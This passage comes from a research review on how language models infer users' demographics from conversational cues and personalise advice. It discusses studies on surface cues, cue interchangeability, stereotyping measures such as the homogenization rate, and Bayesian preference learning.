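The topic of a conversation generally predicted the advice better than demographics, emotion, politeness, readability and dozens of other features did. Among the conversations from India and the United States, a regression on all of these explained 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Llama tended to recommend higher salaries to users who had discussed luxury travel, and lower ones to users who had discussed job searches or tight budgets. Some of the links between topic and advice are hard to explain. Users who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor, and those who had talked about abortion tended to get more favourable legal advice from Gemma but less favourable advice from Qwen.

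In the PRISM conversations, Gemma's salary recommendations for two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic differed by $1,494 on average. The difference was $1,508 when the users had discussed the same topic but belonged to different groups, and $1,678 when they shared a group but had discussed different topics. Topic matters more than group here, though most of the variation remains when both are the same. PRISM has only 22 topics, all broad, so two conversations on the same topic can still have little in common.

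These results suggest a surface-cue response, a third possibility besides category-based and individuated inference. Groups can still end up with different advice, because they don't talk about the same things. If $p_A(t)$ and $p_B(t)$ are the shares of two groups who discuss topic $t$, and $e(t)$ is the effect of that topic on the answer, the gap between their averages is

$$\text{gap} = \sum_t \big(p_A(t) - p_B(t)\big)\, e(t).$$

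Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that mentioning a job search lowers the recommended salary by $2,000, and that 20% of younger users mention one but only 10% of older users do. Younger users will then get recommendations that are $200 lower on average, even if the model does not infer age. The same pattern appears in PRISM, where younger people discussed job searches more often and received slightly lower salary recommendations. Women and non-binary users talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, which was associated with more liberal answers to political questions.

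Whether a lower salary recommendation comes from a stereotype or from a topic makes little difference to users, but it matters to anyone trying to fix it. The researchers told Llama and Qwen to reflect on potential biases and not to favour any group. The number of significant gaps between groups fell from 13 to 1 on political questions but didn't change on benefits and salaries. If the gaps in benefits and salaries come from topics, one would expect this result, because the model isn't favouring a group and has nothing to correct.

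However, adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of the demographic features by only about 14% on average. Some topics may also work through an inference about the user, for instance that someone who discusses luxury travel is wealthy. The researchers had no data on income, so they couldn't have detected this. The effect of talking about pets is a more convincing example of a response to a surface cue, since it's hard to think of a group that people associate with pet owners and that needs to see a doctor more often.

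In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tried to control for topic by writing pairs of conversations in which the assistant's replies covered the same topics. Only one conversation in each pair contained cues to the user's group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, teenage slang or a question about playground games. They then asked for five film recommendations. Depending on the model, between four and seven of the nine sets of cues significantly changed the recommendations. Cues that the user was Black or a child did so in all five models, while cues that the user was white did so in none. When a conversation contained cues to two groups, the change was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate changes. They also found a difference in activations that correlated with the size of the change. Removing it could suppress the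 change, though how well this worked varied by model and attribute.

The cues evidently matter even when the general topic stays the same. But mentioning Kwanzaa slightly changes the topic, and a film about Black family life is a natural recommendation for anyone who mentions it. Showing that the model had inferred the user's race would require a request unrelated to the cue's content.

### Swapping one cue for another

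One way around this problem is to take cues that point to the same group but have little else in common, such as a name, a dialect and a stated label, and check whether they are interchangeable. Two large studies ran versions of this test in 2026.

Two studies that compared demographic cues seem at first to conflict. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested six cues in seven models. Four were a name or a stated label, each placed either in the user's message or in the *system prompt* (the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation). The other two were previous conversations, one written by a person and one by a language model. The results under any two cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found much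 lower correlations across 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and law. For Black users, the effects of African American English correlated with those of other cues at only about 0.49.

Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves. If a question has an obvious answer, a model will give it under every cue, and that alone produces a high correlation. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer the model gave without any cue, so they correlated only the changes, which is a better test of interchangeability.

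Two cues can change a model's answers in similar ways even if the model doesn't infer the same group from both. In the second study, the changes produced by names and by stated labels correlated at 0.84, but the researchers presented both as notes in the chatbot's memory, and the presence of such a note may change the answers whatever it says. The kind of cue affected the changes more than the user's race did. The changes correlated at 0.98 when the researchers used the same kind of cue for Black and for white users, but at only 0.66 when they used different kinds of cue for the same group.

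It is therefore more informative to compare the gap between groups under each cue. A weak cue should produce a smaller gap than a strong one, not reverse it. Yet Tonneau and colleagues found clear reversals in eight of their nine combinations of model and task, for both race and gender. If the direction found with most cues is taken as correct, an auditor who used a single cue would have got the direction of the racial gap wrong about a third of the time.

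Weeber and colleagues found the same inconsistency in gaps between groups. Across 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race, names in the system prompt produced a significant gap in only 1, conversations written by people in 9, and labels that users stated themselves in 20. Another cue produced exactly the same set of gaps in just 2 of the 9 cases where conversations produced one. Recommended salaries, for example, were up to $5,000 higher for older users than for younger ones, but only when the prompt stated their age.

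A stated label may have so much influence because it looks like a request. People who mention their age before asking about a salary usually want the answer to take it into account, and a model trained on human conversations could have learned this. A name in the system prompt doesn't suggest that the user wants it taken into account.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue pointed to a Black user.

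| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The ranges for names come from three different lists. OLMo 2 7B recognised 65.1% of the stated labels and took nearly everyone else for white. It never answered "Black" when the user wrote in African American English, but its advice changed more with this dialect than that of any other model. Depending on the task, the outcome was up to 8% higher or lower than for the same request in standard English. This is the clearest evidence of a surface-cue response in any of these studies, because the answer changed with the wording and the model showed no sign of having inferred a race. (It could still have made a guess that it didn't report, as Gemma may have done with its Asian users.)

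Readability is one surface feature that seems to matter. African American English lowered the reading level of the prompts, while earlier conversations raised it. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task.

When a model does assign a user to a group, the assignment probably affects its advice. The race a model guessed predicted its answers in seven of the nine combinations, and in those seven it had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to convey. With GPT-5.2, the guess was associated with a $1,239 difference in recommended salary. The regression can't fully establish that the guess affects the advice, because models mostly guessed "Black" when the prompt explicitly said the user was Black, and a stated label might affect the answer in other ways.

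Together with the miso soup conversations, these results suggest that whether a language model assigns a user to a category depends heavily on how explicit the cue is. A stated label nearly always leads the model to do so, a series of stereotypical interests sometimes does, and a name or an ordinary conversation usually doesn't. The models differ in this from Ines, who couldn't help seeing that Walter was old.

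### Voices, and the difference between missing a group and ignoring it

Walter's voice would also have revealed his age. Speech models, which process audio directly, get such cues whenever someone talks to them, so their situation is closer to the one the psychologists studied. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun et al., 2026) tested eight speech models with synthetic voices. In one task, the model heard a speaker and chose between a continuation that fitted a stereotype of the speaker's group and one that contradicted it. An unbiased model would choose the stereotypical continuation half the time.

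However, a model could score near 50% either because it inferred that the speaker was old but did not rely on that inference, or because it did not make the inference. To distinguish these cases, the researchers asked the models to classify the speakers by age and repeated the main task with the speaker's age stated in the text.

| Model | Correctly classified older speakers | Stereotypical choices, voice only | Stereotypical choices, age stated |
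|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% | 85.3% |
| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% | 75.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44.3% | 54.2% |

Voxtral appeared to be the fairest of the four models when given only the voice, at least partly because it rarely recognised older speakers. When their age was given in text, it chose the stereotypical continuation three times out of four. Qwen3-Omni identified speakers' ages very well from the voice but hardly used this information until the age appeared in the text. Audio Flamingo 3 failed to recognise any of the older speakers, but its choices stayed close to balanced even when the text gave their age.

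Qwen3-Omni's result is harder to interpret than Voxtral's. Qwen3-Omni may infer a speaker's age in every conversation but give it little weight, or it may infer the age only when asked, in which case it doesn't categorize speakers by age in ordinary use. The classification test can't distinguish these possibilities, because asking for the speaker's age prompts the model to infer it.

Another task in the same study makes the second explanation more plausible. The researchers told the models to take the speaker's gender into account when choosing between products, such as two razors that were identical except for the words "Men's" and "Women's". On average, the models had classified 83.2% of male speakers correctly, yet they chose the right product for only 51.1% of them. They did well when the text stated the speaker's gender. Most of the models therefore failed to use the gender they could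 recognise from the voice, even when explicitly told to.

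## Whether answers track the person or the group average

If a prompt includes a demographic profile that gives the user's age as 57 and his job as clerical, the model doesn't have to infer either from his hobbies. The open question is how it uses these labels. Zhong and colleagues studied this in seven models, drawing on Fiske and Neuberg, and concluded that profiles lead models to stereotype and that conversation partly reverses this. Some of their data support the claim about profiles, but their main experiment on conversation couldn't have shown that a model's answers had come to reflect the individual user.

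### Guessing a stranger's survey answers

Zhong and colleagues tested predictions about 1,000 respondents drawn at random from the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs. They chose 55 multiple-choice questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. One question is about how important friends are in the respondent's life, and another is about whether competition is good or harmful.

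Each model answered the survey questions in three conditions. With *no profile*, it answered from its "general perspective", so its answers were the same for every respondent. With a *profile*, the prompt listed the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. With a *dialogue*, the model read a conversation in which a user asked a chatbot for career or investment advice, then answered the survey as that user.

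Let $m_u$ be the model's 55 answers for respondent $u$, and $h_u$ the respondent's own. The study measures accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u r(m_u, h_u),$$

where $r$ is the correlation across the 55 questions and $N$ is the number of respondents. It measures stereotyping by the *homogenization rate*,

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \mathbb{1}\big(\lVert m_u - c_g\rVert < \lVert h_u - c_g\rVert\big).$$

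Here $c_g$ is the group centroid, the median answer to each question among people in the respondent's group, such as an age band. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rate is the share of respondents for whom the model's answers lie closer to the centroid than their own answers do. The researchers calculated it for each of the six attributes and took the average. For comparison, they replaced the model's answers with those of another real person from the same group and got a rate of about 50%.

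| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment dialogue | Rate, profile | Rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
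| DeepSeek V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised accuracy in five of the seven models, and the most accurate models tended to have high homogenization rates. Zhong and colleagues infer that the gains come from pulling people towards their group's average. With dialogues, the homogenization rate fell in every model, to below 50% in five of them.

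Qwen 2.5 7B reached an accuracy of 0.599 when it gave all 1,000 people the same answers, almost as good as any model did with a profile. Accuracy here is a correlation across questions, so it is high for any model that predicts which questions people generally answer with high numbers and which with low ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) points out that such a score can be high even if the model uses no information about the person. Most of the accuracy in the table comes from predicting how people answer in general, so we can learn about groups or individuals only from the changes between columns.

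### What the best possible guess would score

A forecaster who has seen millions of completed surveys might be asked to guess a 57-year-old clerk's answers from his profile. Her best guess for each question is the typical answer of people with that profile, because the profile contains nothing about how he differs from them.

Her answers will be close to the centroid for his age, but not exactly on it, since she also knows his education, occupation and so on. If these other attributes explain 10% of the variation among people of his age, her answers will lie about a third as far from the centroid as a typical person's do ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$). Over 55 questions, hardly anyone's own answers lie that close, so her homogenization rate would be near 100%.

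The 50% baseline is therefore the wrong standard for a model that has only a profile. It assumes a comparison between two real people, who are by symmetry equally likely to be closer to the centroid. A model's best guess leaves out the individual differences it can't know about, so it is nearly always closer to the centroid than a real person is. Even with good evidence about the clerk, the ideal weighting would still move the estimates for her some way towards the group.

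The study defines stereotyping as disregarding individual evidence, but the profile condition included no such evidence, so models could only infer from categories. GPT-5.1's rate of 80.8% was lower than the forecaster's. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 28.0%, but its answers were less accurate with a profile than without one. A model that picked answers at random would also have a very low rate.

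This also affects how to interpret the results on model size. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had a higher homogenization rate with profiles, which the study describes as scaling towards more stereotyping. The larger models' profile answers were also more accurate (0.605 versus 0.494 for Llama, and 0.617 versus 0.550 for Qwen). One would expect both differences if the larger models were simply better forecasters.

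Zhong and colleagues ran a *permutation test* to check whether closeness to the centroid depended on the group. They shuffled the group labels among the respondents 10,000 times and recalculated the rate after each shuffle. A model passed for an attribute if its real rate was higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. Five models passed for all six attributes, Qwen 2.5 7B passed for three, and Llama 3.1 8B passed for one.

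The forecaster would also pass this test. The test can detect whether a model uses the group, which a model should do when it has no other information, but it can't detect whether the model uses the group too much.

The group's effect may also be fairly small. With the correct labels, GPT-5.1's rate was on average 5.43 standard deviations above its mean with shuffled labels. If shuffling makes the rate vary by no more than ordinary sampling error, one standard deviation is at most about 1.2 percentage points, so the correct labels added only about 7 points. The rate with shuffled labels would have been around 74%. On this rough estimate, GPT-5.1's answers were near the centroid mostly because it gave everyone fairly typical answers, whatever their group.

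### A conversation with an invented clerk

The claim about conversation depends on what the dialogues contained. GPT-5 played the user, working from a respondent's demographic record but not the survey answers. In the published example, it plays a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia who asks how to boost his career and income, and then which short certificate would raise his pay fastest. He expresses no view on religion, politics, family or the survey's other main topics.

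Even if he had, GPT-5 would have invented the view. It knew nothing about the real man beyond his demographic record, so no method could predict his answers better from the dialogue than from the full record. The example dialogue mentions Serbia where the profile gives only the continent, but a country is still a group. The forecaster would stay about as close to the average of his groups as before, so something other than evidence about his values moved the models away from that average.

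The researchers also cut the career dialogues short, to see how much conversation was needed. The table shows the homogenization rate for 200 respondents.

| Model | Profile | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78.7% | 61.6% | 56.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 72.9% |

On average, the user's side of the conversation grew from 25 words after one turn to 172 after five, while 71% of the demographic keywords were already in the first turn. Zhong and colleagues suggest that individual details override the prototype as they accumulate. That could be true of the character, since GPT-5.1 may well have formed a picture of an impatient, practical clerk who wants quick results and answered as he would. But the study scores the model's answers against those of a different person. To test this reading,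 researchers could generate several characters from one profile and check whether the model gives each of them distinct answers that stay the same when it takes the survey again.

There are also less interesting explanations. The profile prompt asked for personalised responses from a chatbot, while the dialogue prompt told the model to adopt the user's perspective, and playing a role might produce less typical answers. The change of prompt probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5.1's drop, because its rate was still above 80% after three turns. GPT-5.1's rate also varied with the topic for the same respondents. It was 20.7% after career advice and 44.1% after investment advice, which looks more like a response to surface cues than a better view of the person.

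Some of the change comes from confusion about the answer scale. Llama 3.1 8B rated the Serbian clerk's confidence in elections from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("none at all"). Given the profile, it chose 3. After each dialogue it chose 1, but it explained one answer by saying he had a great deal of confidence and the other by saying he had none.

If conversation had brought out the individuals, their answers should also have become more varied. Instead, answers varied less within groups with dialogues than with profiles in six of the seven models, all except GPT-5.1. The study also compared the model's distance from the centroid with the person's own, and the average difference moved towards the centroid in five models. That is hard to reconcile with the falling homogenization rate unless a minority of respondents dominates the average.

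### Further from the group and further from the person

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 0.613 with a profile to 0.574 with investment dialogues and 0.539 with career dialogues. Both dialogue scores are below the 0.584 it achieved with no user information. Career dialogues produced the lowest homogenization rate as well as the lowest accuracy. Three other models were also less accurate with either kind of dialogue than with no profile.

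For example, suppose Walter, the 75-year-old who taught himself to code, answers four questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The median answers for his age group are 8, 6, 4 and 2, and his own are 10, 5, 5 and 2. The Euclidean distance between his answers and the group's centroid, made up of those four medians, is 2.4.

| Model's answers for Walter | Distance from centroid | Distance from Walter | Correlation with Walter | Counts as homogenized? |
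|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4, 2 (the centroid itself) | 0 | 2.4 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 6, 7, 6, 2 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.61 | No |
| 10, 5, 4, 2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.99 | Yes |

The answers in the middle row differ from the centroid, but mostly in the wrong direction. They are the worst prediction of Walter, yet they are the only ones that would not count as homogenized under the homogenization rate. The answers in the last row match three of his four exactly, but they count as homogenized because they are slightly closer to the centroid than his own answers are.

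The rate depends on how far the model and the person each are from the centroid. It doesn't account for how far the model is from the person, which is what matters to Walter.

### Real conversations and remembered values

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 conversations from PRISM, which are a better test in one respect because real people wrote them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked participants to have some of their conversations about something that mattered to them or that people in their community would disagree about. Many of the conversations should therefore contain individuating information about their values.

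In three of the four models tested, the answers were 11% to 16% further from the demographic centroids after the real conversation than with a profile. For Llama 3.1 70B, the increase was 2% and could have been chance. However, the PRISM participants didn't answer the World Values Survey, so nobody can check whether the models moved towards them or just away from the average. Kirk and colleagues did ask participants to describe their values and core beliefs in their own words. Raters could compare those descriptions with the models' answers as a rough check.

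The researchers also tested what happens when a chatbot remembers a user's values. They gave GPT-5.1 the profile and a few statements based on the respondent's real survey answers, such as that he strongly values family or is sceptical of government. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers suggest that the statements acted as "demographic fingerprints", since values differ between groups.

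But these statements are the only individuating information about real respondents in the main part of the study. An ideal predictor given them would on average move away from the centroid, so the rise is odd. GPT-5.1 may have treated "values family" as a sign of a conventional person and filled in the rest accordingly, as Ines did when she decided Walter must be a retired engineer. It may also have made better predictions. The published results include the homogenization rate for this condition but not the accuracy, so we can't tell which happened.

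### Group differences that are too large

A better sign that a model overuses groups is that it exaggerates the differences between them. The forecaster's guesses vary too little within each group, but their group averages are right. If old and young people differ by one point on average on some question, her average guesses for them also differ by about one point. A model whose average guesses differ by two points is giving the label too much weight.

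Zhong and colleagues report this measure in an appendix. When the models were given profiles, the distances between groups were 3% to 77% larger than in the human data for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1, which had one of the highest homogenization rates, they were 5% smaller. When the models were given dialogues, the distances shrank in all seven and fell below the human level in five. This fits the earlier finding that a stated label has more influence than a subtler cue, and it is the study's best support for the claim that profiles encourage stereotyping. But a weaker group effect is not the same as individuation, and for some models the distances became much too small.

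Newer models show the same exaggeration with political parties. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of respondents to three American surveys. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as the real one, and largest for GPT-6.1 Sol. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people. A chatbot that reasons this way would infer far too much about a user's other opinions from how she votes.

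The exaggerated version of a group is also a poor guide to the real group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On World Values Survey questions, the table predicted the exact answer 38.8% of the time, while the models, when asked for a single answer, did so 17.0% to 24.9% of the time. A model that replied with the group's typical answer would have matched the table. These models tracked neither the person nor the actual group, and seem to have relied on an inaccurate idea of what such people think.

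In the same study, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. This gap is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a forecaster who knew only people's politics would give the same answer to everyone with the same views, so politics would explain all of the variation in her answers.

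### Spread is not individuality

A model's predictions can vary too little within a group even when the model isn't stereotyping, though researchers often treat a narrow range as a sign of it. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, had six recent models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people from profiles covering their demographics and many of their attitudes and circumstances. Within income groups, the predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's real answers. Two ordinary statistical methods trained on real answers to the same question also predicted too little variation. Any method that gives its best guess will do this when the profile leaves part of the outcome unexplained.

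The study also tested the effect of changing only the income label in a person's profile. Moving it from the lowest to the highest of ten positions raised Claude Sonnet 5's prediction by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. Real people at the two ends differ by about 2 points, but some of that difference must be due to other things that vary with income, such as health or employment. The label's effect may therefore be too large, though confirming this would require knowing how much income matters among otherwise similar people.

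A model can produce a realistic spread of answers without reflecting any individual's views. Bang and colleagues made their simulated respondents more varied by assigning each one random departures from the party line. This brought the correlations between opinions closer to those of real people, but the departures had no connection with the respondents' own views. Common alternatives, such as raising the randomness of the model's output or adding a life story, mostly added noise. With these methods, one model's answers were only 33% to 59% as consistent on a retest as people's answers were after ten days.

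Fine-tuning can produce the same false improvement. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's survey answers. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But it could explain just 1.7% of the variation in how particular people depart from the average on particular questions, down from 4.3% before fine-tuning.

### What would settle the question

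A test of whether answers track the person has to compare departures from the average. Ahn and colleagues did this for four datasets, measuring how far the models' answers and people's answers departed from the average human answer to each question. The models' departures explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in people's departures. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

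They also checked that the small remaining match concerned individuals. In one dataset, it fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% when they reassigned each person's predictions to someone else. Another dataset included people who had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in their departures from the average was stable, so even a perfect predictor could not have explained more.

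To apply this to chatbots, researchers would need people who complete the values survey and also have ordinary conversations with a model. The model would predict each person's survey answers from a profile, from the conversation, and from both, with the same instructions each time. Researchers should subtract the average for people with the same profile, because subtracting the average for everyone would still give the model credit for knowing the group.

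Researchers should also swap conversations between people with the same profile, such as two 57-year-old clerks. If the model predicts one clerk's answers just as well after reading the other's conversation, it has learned only what clerks of that age have in common.

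## How inferences change as evidence about the person builds up

The Serbian clerk's conversation about certificates contained nothing about the real man's values. Other experiments have given models evidence from the person themselves, such as the flights they chose or the opinions they stated, which lets researchers check whether a model's inferences about someone improve as it learns more.

Suppose Walter starts using a chatbot to book his trips. When he mentions that he is 75, a model at the category end would infer what he wants, perhaps an aisle seat and no connections, and would hardly revise this afterwards. A model nearer the individuated end would predict his next choice better after each trip, but the improvement should slow down. If the group mean counts as much as four observations, as in the earlier example, the first trip raises the weight on Walter's own record by 0.20 and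 the fifth by only 0.06, so a levelling off in accuracy doesn't prove that the model has stopped learning.

Predictions that improve as evidence builds up don't prove individuation either. After Walter books two cheap flights with long layovers, the model might classify him as a budget traveller and start suggesting hostels. Its predictions could well improve, because many people who book such flights want hostels, but it would only have recategorized him. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether the model can distinguish Walter from other budget travellers. They also need to compare its predictions with a guess that ignores the user, since most people like cheap flights.

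### Learning from someone's choices

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models act as flight booking assistants for simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model saw the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, recommended one, and then learned which one the user preferred. After every round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of flights. Nothing indicated that a user belonged to any group, so the model could learn about users only from their choices.

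Each user has a weight $\theta_k$ for each of the four features, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and picks the flight with the highest value of

$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \theta_k\, o_k,$$

where $o_k$ is the flight's value on feature $k$. Leaving out the user who doesn't care about anything, there are $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible users. For comparison, the researchers built a *Bayesian Assistant*. It starts by treating all 624 as equally likely, and after each choice it uses Bayes' theorem to shift probability towards the users who would have made that choice.

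Some choices are more diagnostic than others. In a simpler version with only price and duration, there are 24 possible users. Suppose a user picks a cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one, and the differences in price and duration are equally large. Ten of the 24 would clearly prefer this flight. Seven of those ten dislike high prices, while the other three choose it because they like long flights. If the two flights differ only in price and the user picks the cheaper one, ten possible users again remain, but all ten dislike high prices.

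The table shows how often each assistant recommended the right flight. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
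| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models improved little after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five made a meaningful difference. Llama 3 70B, however, kept improving and gained more than the human participants, who saw only 48 of the 624 users.

Qiu and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on two sets of examples, one from an assistant that always recommended the right flight and one from the Bayesian Assistant, which often guesses wrong in the early rounds. All three models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's examples. The researchers had hypothesized that copying its early guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs. An assistant that is right in the first round can't teach this, because the user hasn't yet done anything that explains its answer.

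Training on flights also raised Gemma's final accuracy on other tasks, from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on real products in a simulated online shop. Unlike the original version, the trained model was sensitive to how much a choice revealed about the user.

When 500 people took the role of the user, the original models did well almost from the start but didn't improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to people's predictable preferences, such as wanting cheaper flights. In such a test, a guess that suits nearly everyone can look like personalisation. A participant who preferred expensive flights would probably have gained little by choosing them repeatedly.

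### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Part of the difficulty is using an inference once the models have made it. Qiu and colleagues also had the simulated user ask the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how much he cared about price and each of the other features. The recommendations they calculated from these ratings were generally more accurate than the ones the models gave directly.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers used linear probes to read the user's preferences from the model's activations, then calculated recommendations from them. For the version trained on correct answers, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 69% to 78%, so the model contained information about the user that it wasn't fully using. For the version trained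 on Bayesian guesses, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%.

They then mixed in activations typical of a different preference, such as a strong liking for low prices, and tested whether the recommendation changed when the new preference required it and otherwise stayed the same. With both cases weighted equally, the Bayesian-trained version got this right 77% of the time. The version trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance. Editing a single token in a single layer had no effect, which suggests that the information is spread over many positions.

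The same study is relevant to whether pieces of evidence shape an impression together, as Kunda and Thagard propose, or change it step by step. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which earlier tokens the Bayesian-trained model could attend to. Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell to 68% when the model could only gather all the evidence at once, and to 56% when it could only pass a running estimate from one round to the next. This slightly favours Kunda and Thagard's account, though the model evidently relies on more than either restriction allows. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either trained version, so neither showed the primacy effect that Tetlock found in people who didn't expect to justify their impressions.

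### Newer models and longer records

The untrained models in Qiu and colleagues' experiment are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models make better use of a growing record. In *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark based on logs of user behaviour, all the models improved as they received more records. For the strongest, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the first record helped most and later ones helped less and less. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved unevenly, and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B barely improved.

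The curve for the strong models has the shape that the weighting formula predicts for an ideal judge, but a model that picked a type based on the first record and then made small corrections would produce much the same curve.

Models can also infer too much from the evidence. *BayesBench* (2026) tracked models' beliefs over several turns and compared them with those of an ideal reasoner. Larger models were better at identifying a user's type, but in a task about biased coins they could become more certain than the evidence justified. Kahneman and Tversky's participants made a similar mistake when they put too much trust in sketchy descriptions of engineers and lawyers. A chatbot that made this mistake would seem responsive to each user while reading too much into a remark or two.

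### A person's own statements against their demographics

Flight preferences are simple, and the simulated users had no demographics to weigh against their choices. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) compared demographics and choices directly. They turned the World Values Survey into short first-person statements, such as "I feel very secure these days". A model read up to 200 statements that a real respondent had chosen, then predicted the same person's choices on 39 other questions. The researchers repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions for each of 800 people.

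The broad version of the questions mostly asks which side a person is on, while the fine version also asks how strongly.

| Predictor | Broad | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 65.0% | 48.7% |
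| The most common answer among people with similar statements | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on other respondents, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

On the broad questions, 50 statements were about as useful to GPT-4o as the demographics, and 200 were more useful. Adding demographics to the statements gave only a small, statistically insignificant gain. The weaker GPT-4o mini still benefited clearly from demographics. Jiang and colleagues think this is because it struggles to interpret the statements, which would fit Fiske and Neuberg's claim that a perceiver who lacks the capacity to process attributes relies on the category.

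But GPT-4o never did as well as a rule that gives everyone the most common answer. On the fine questions, it did worse with 200 of a person's own statements than with a few labels. Some of its improvement on the broad questions may come from learning how people answer such surveys, which it could pick up from any respondent's 200 statements, rather than from learning about the individual. Giving the model someone else's statements would show how much of the gain remains.

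The statements did contain a great deal of information about the person. Jiang and colleagues trained and tested one version of Llama 3.1 8B on demographics alone and another on statements. On the broad questions, the demographics version reached 67.4% accuracy, about 2.5 points higher than always guessing the most common answer. The statements version reached 73.5%, 8.5 points above that baseline, so statements improved accuracy more than three times as much as demographics did.

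The rule that looks up people with similar statements also predicts a person's answers from a group. This report still counts the prediction as individuated inference because the person's own answers define the group, though Fiske and Neuberg might call it recategorization into a very narrow subtype. The difference matters most for unusual combinations of views. If someone shares nearly all her opinions with a group of religious conservatives but has said that she supports abortion, the model should not predict the group's answer for her on a closely related question.

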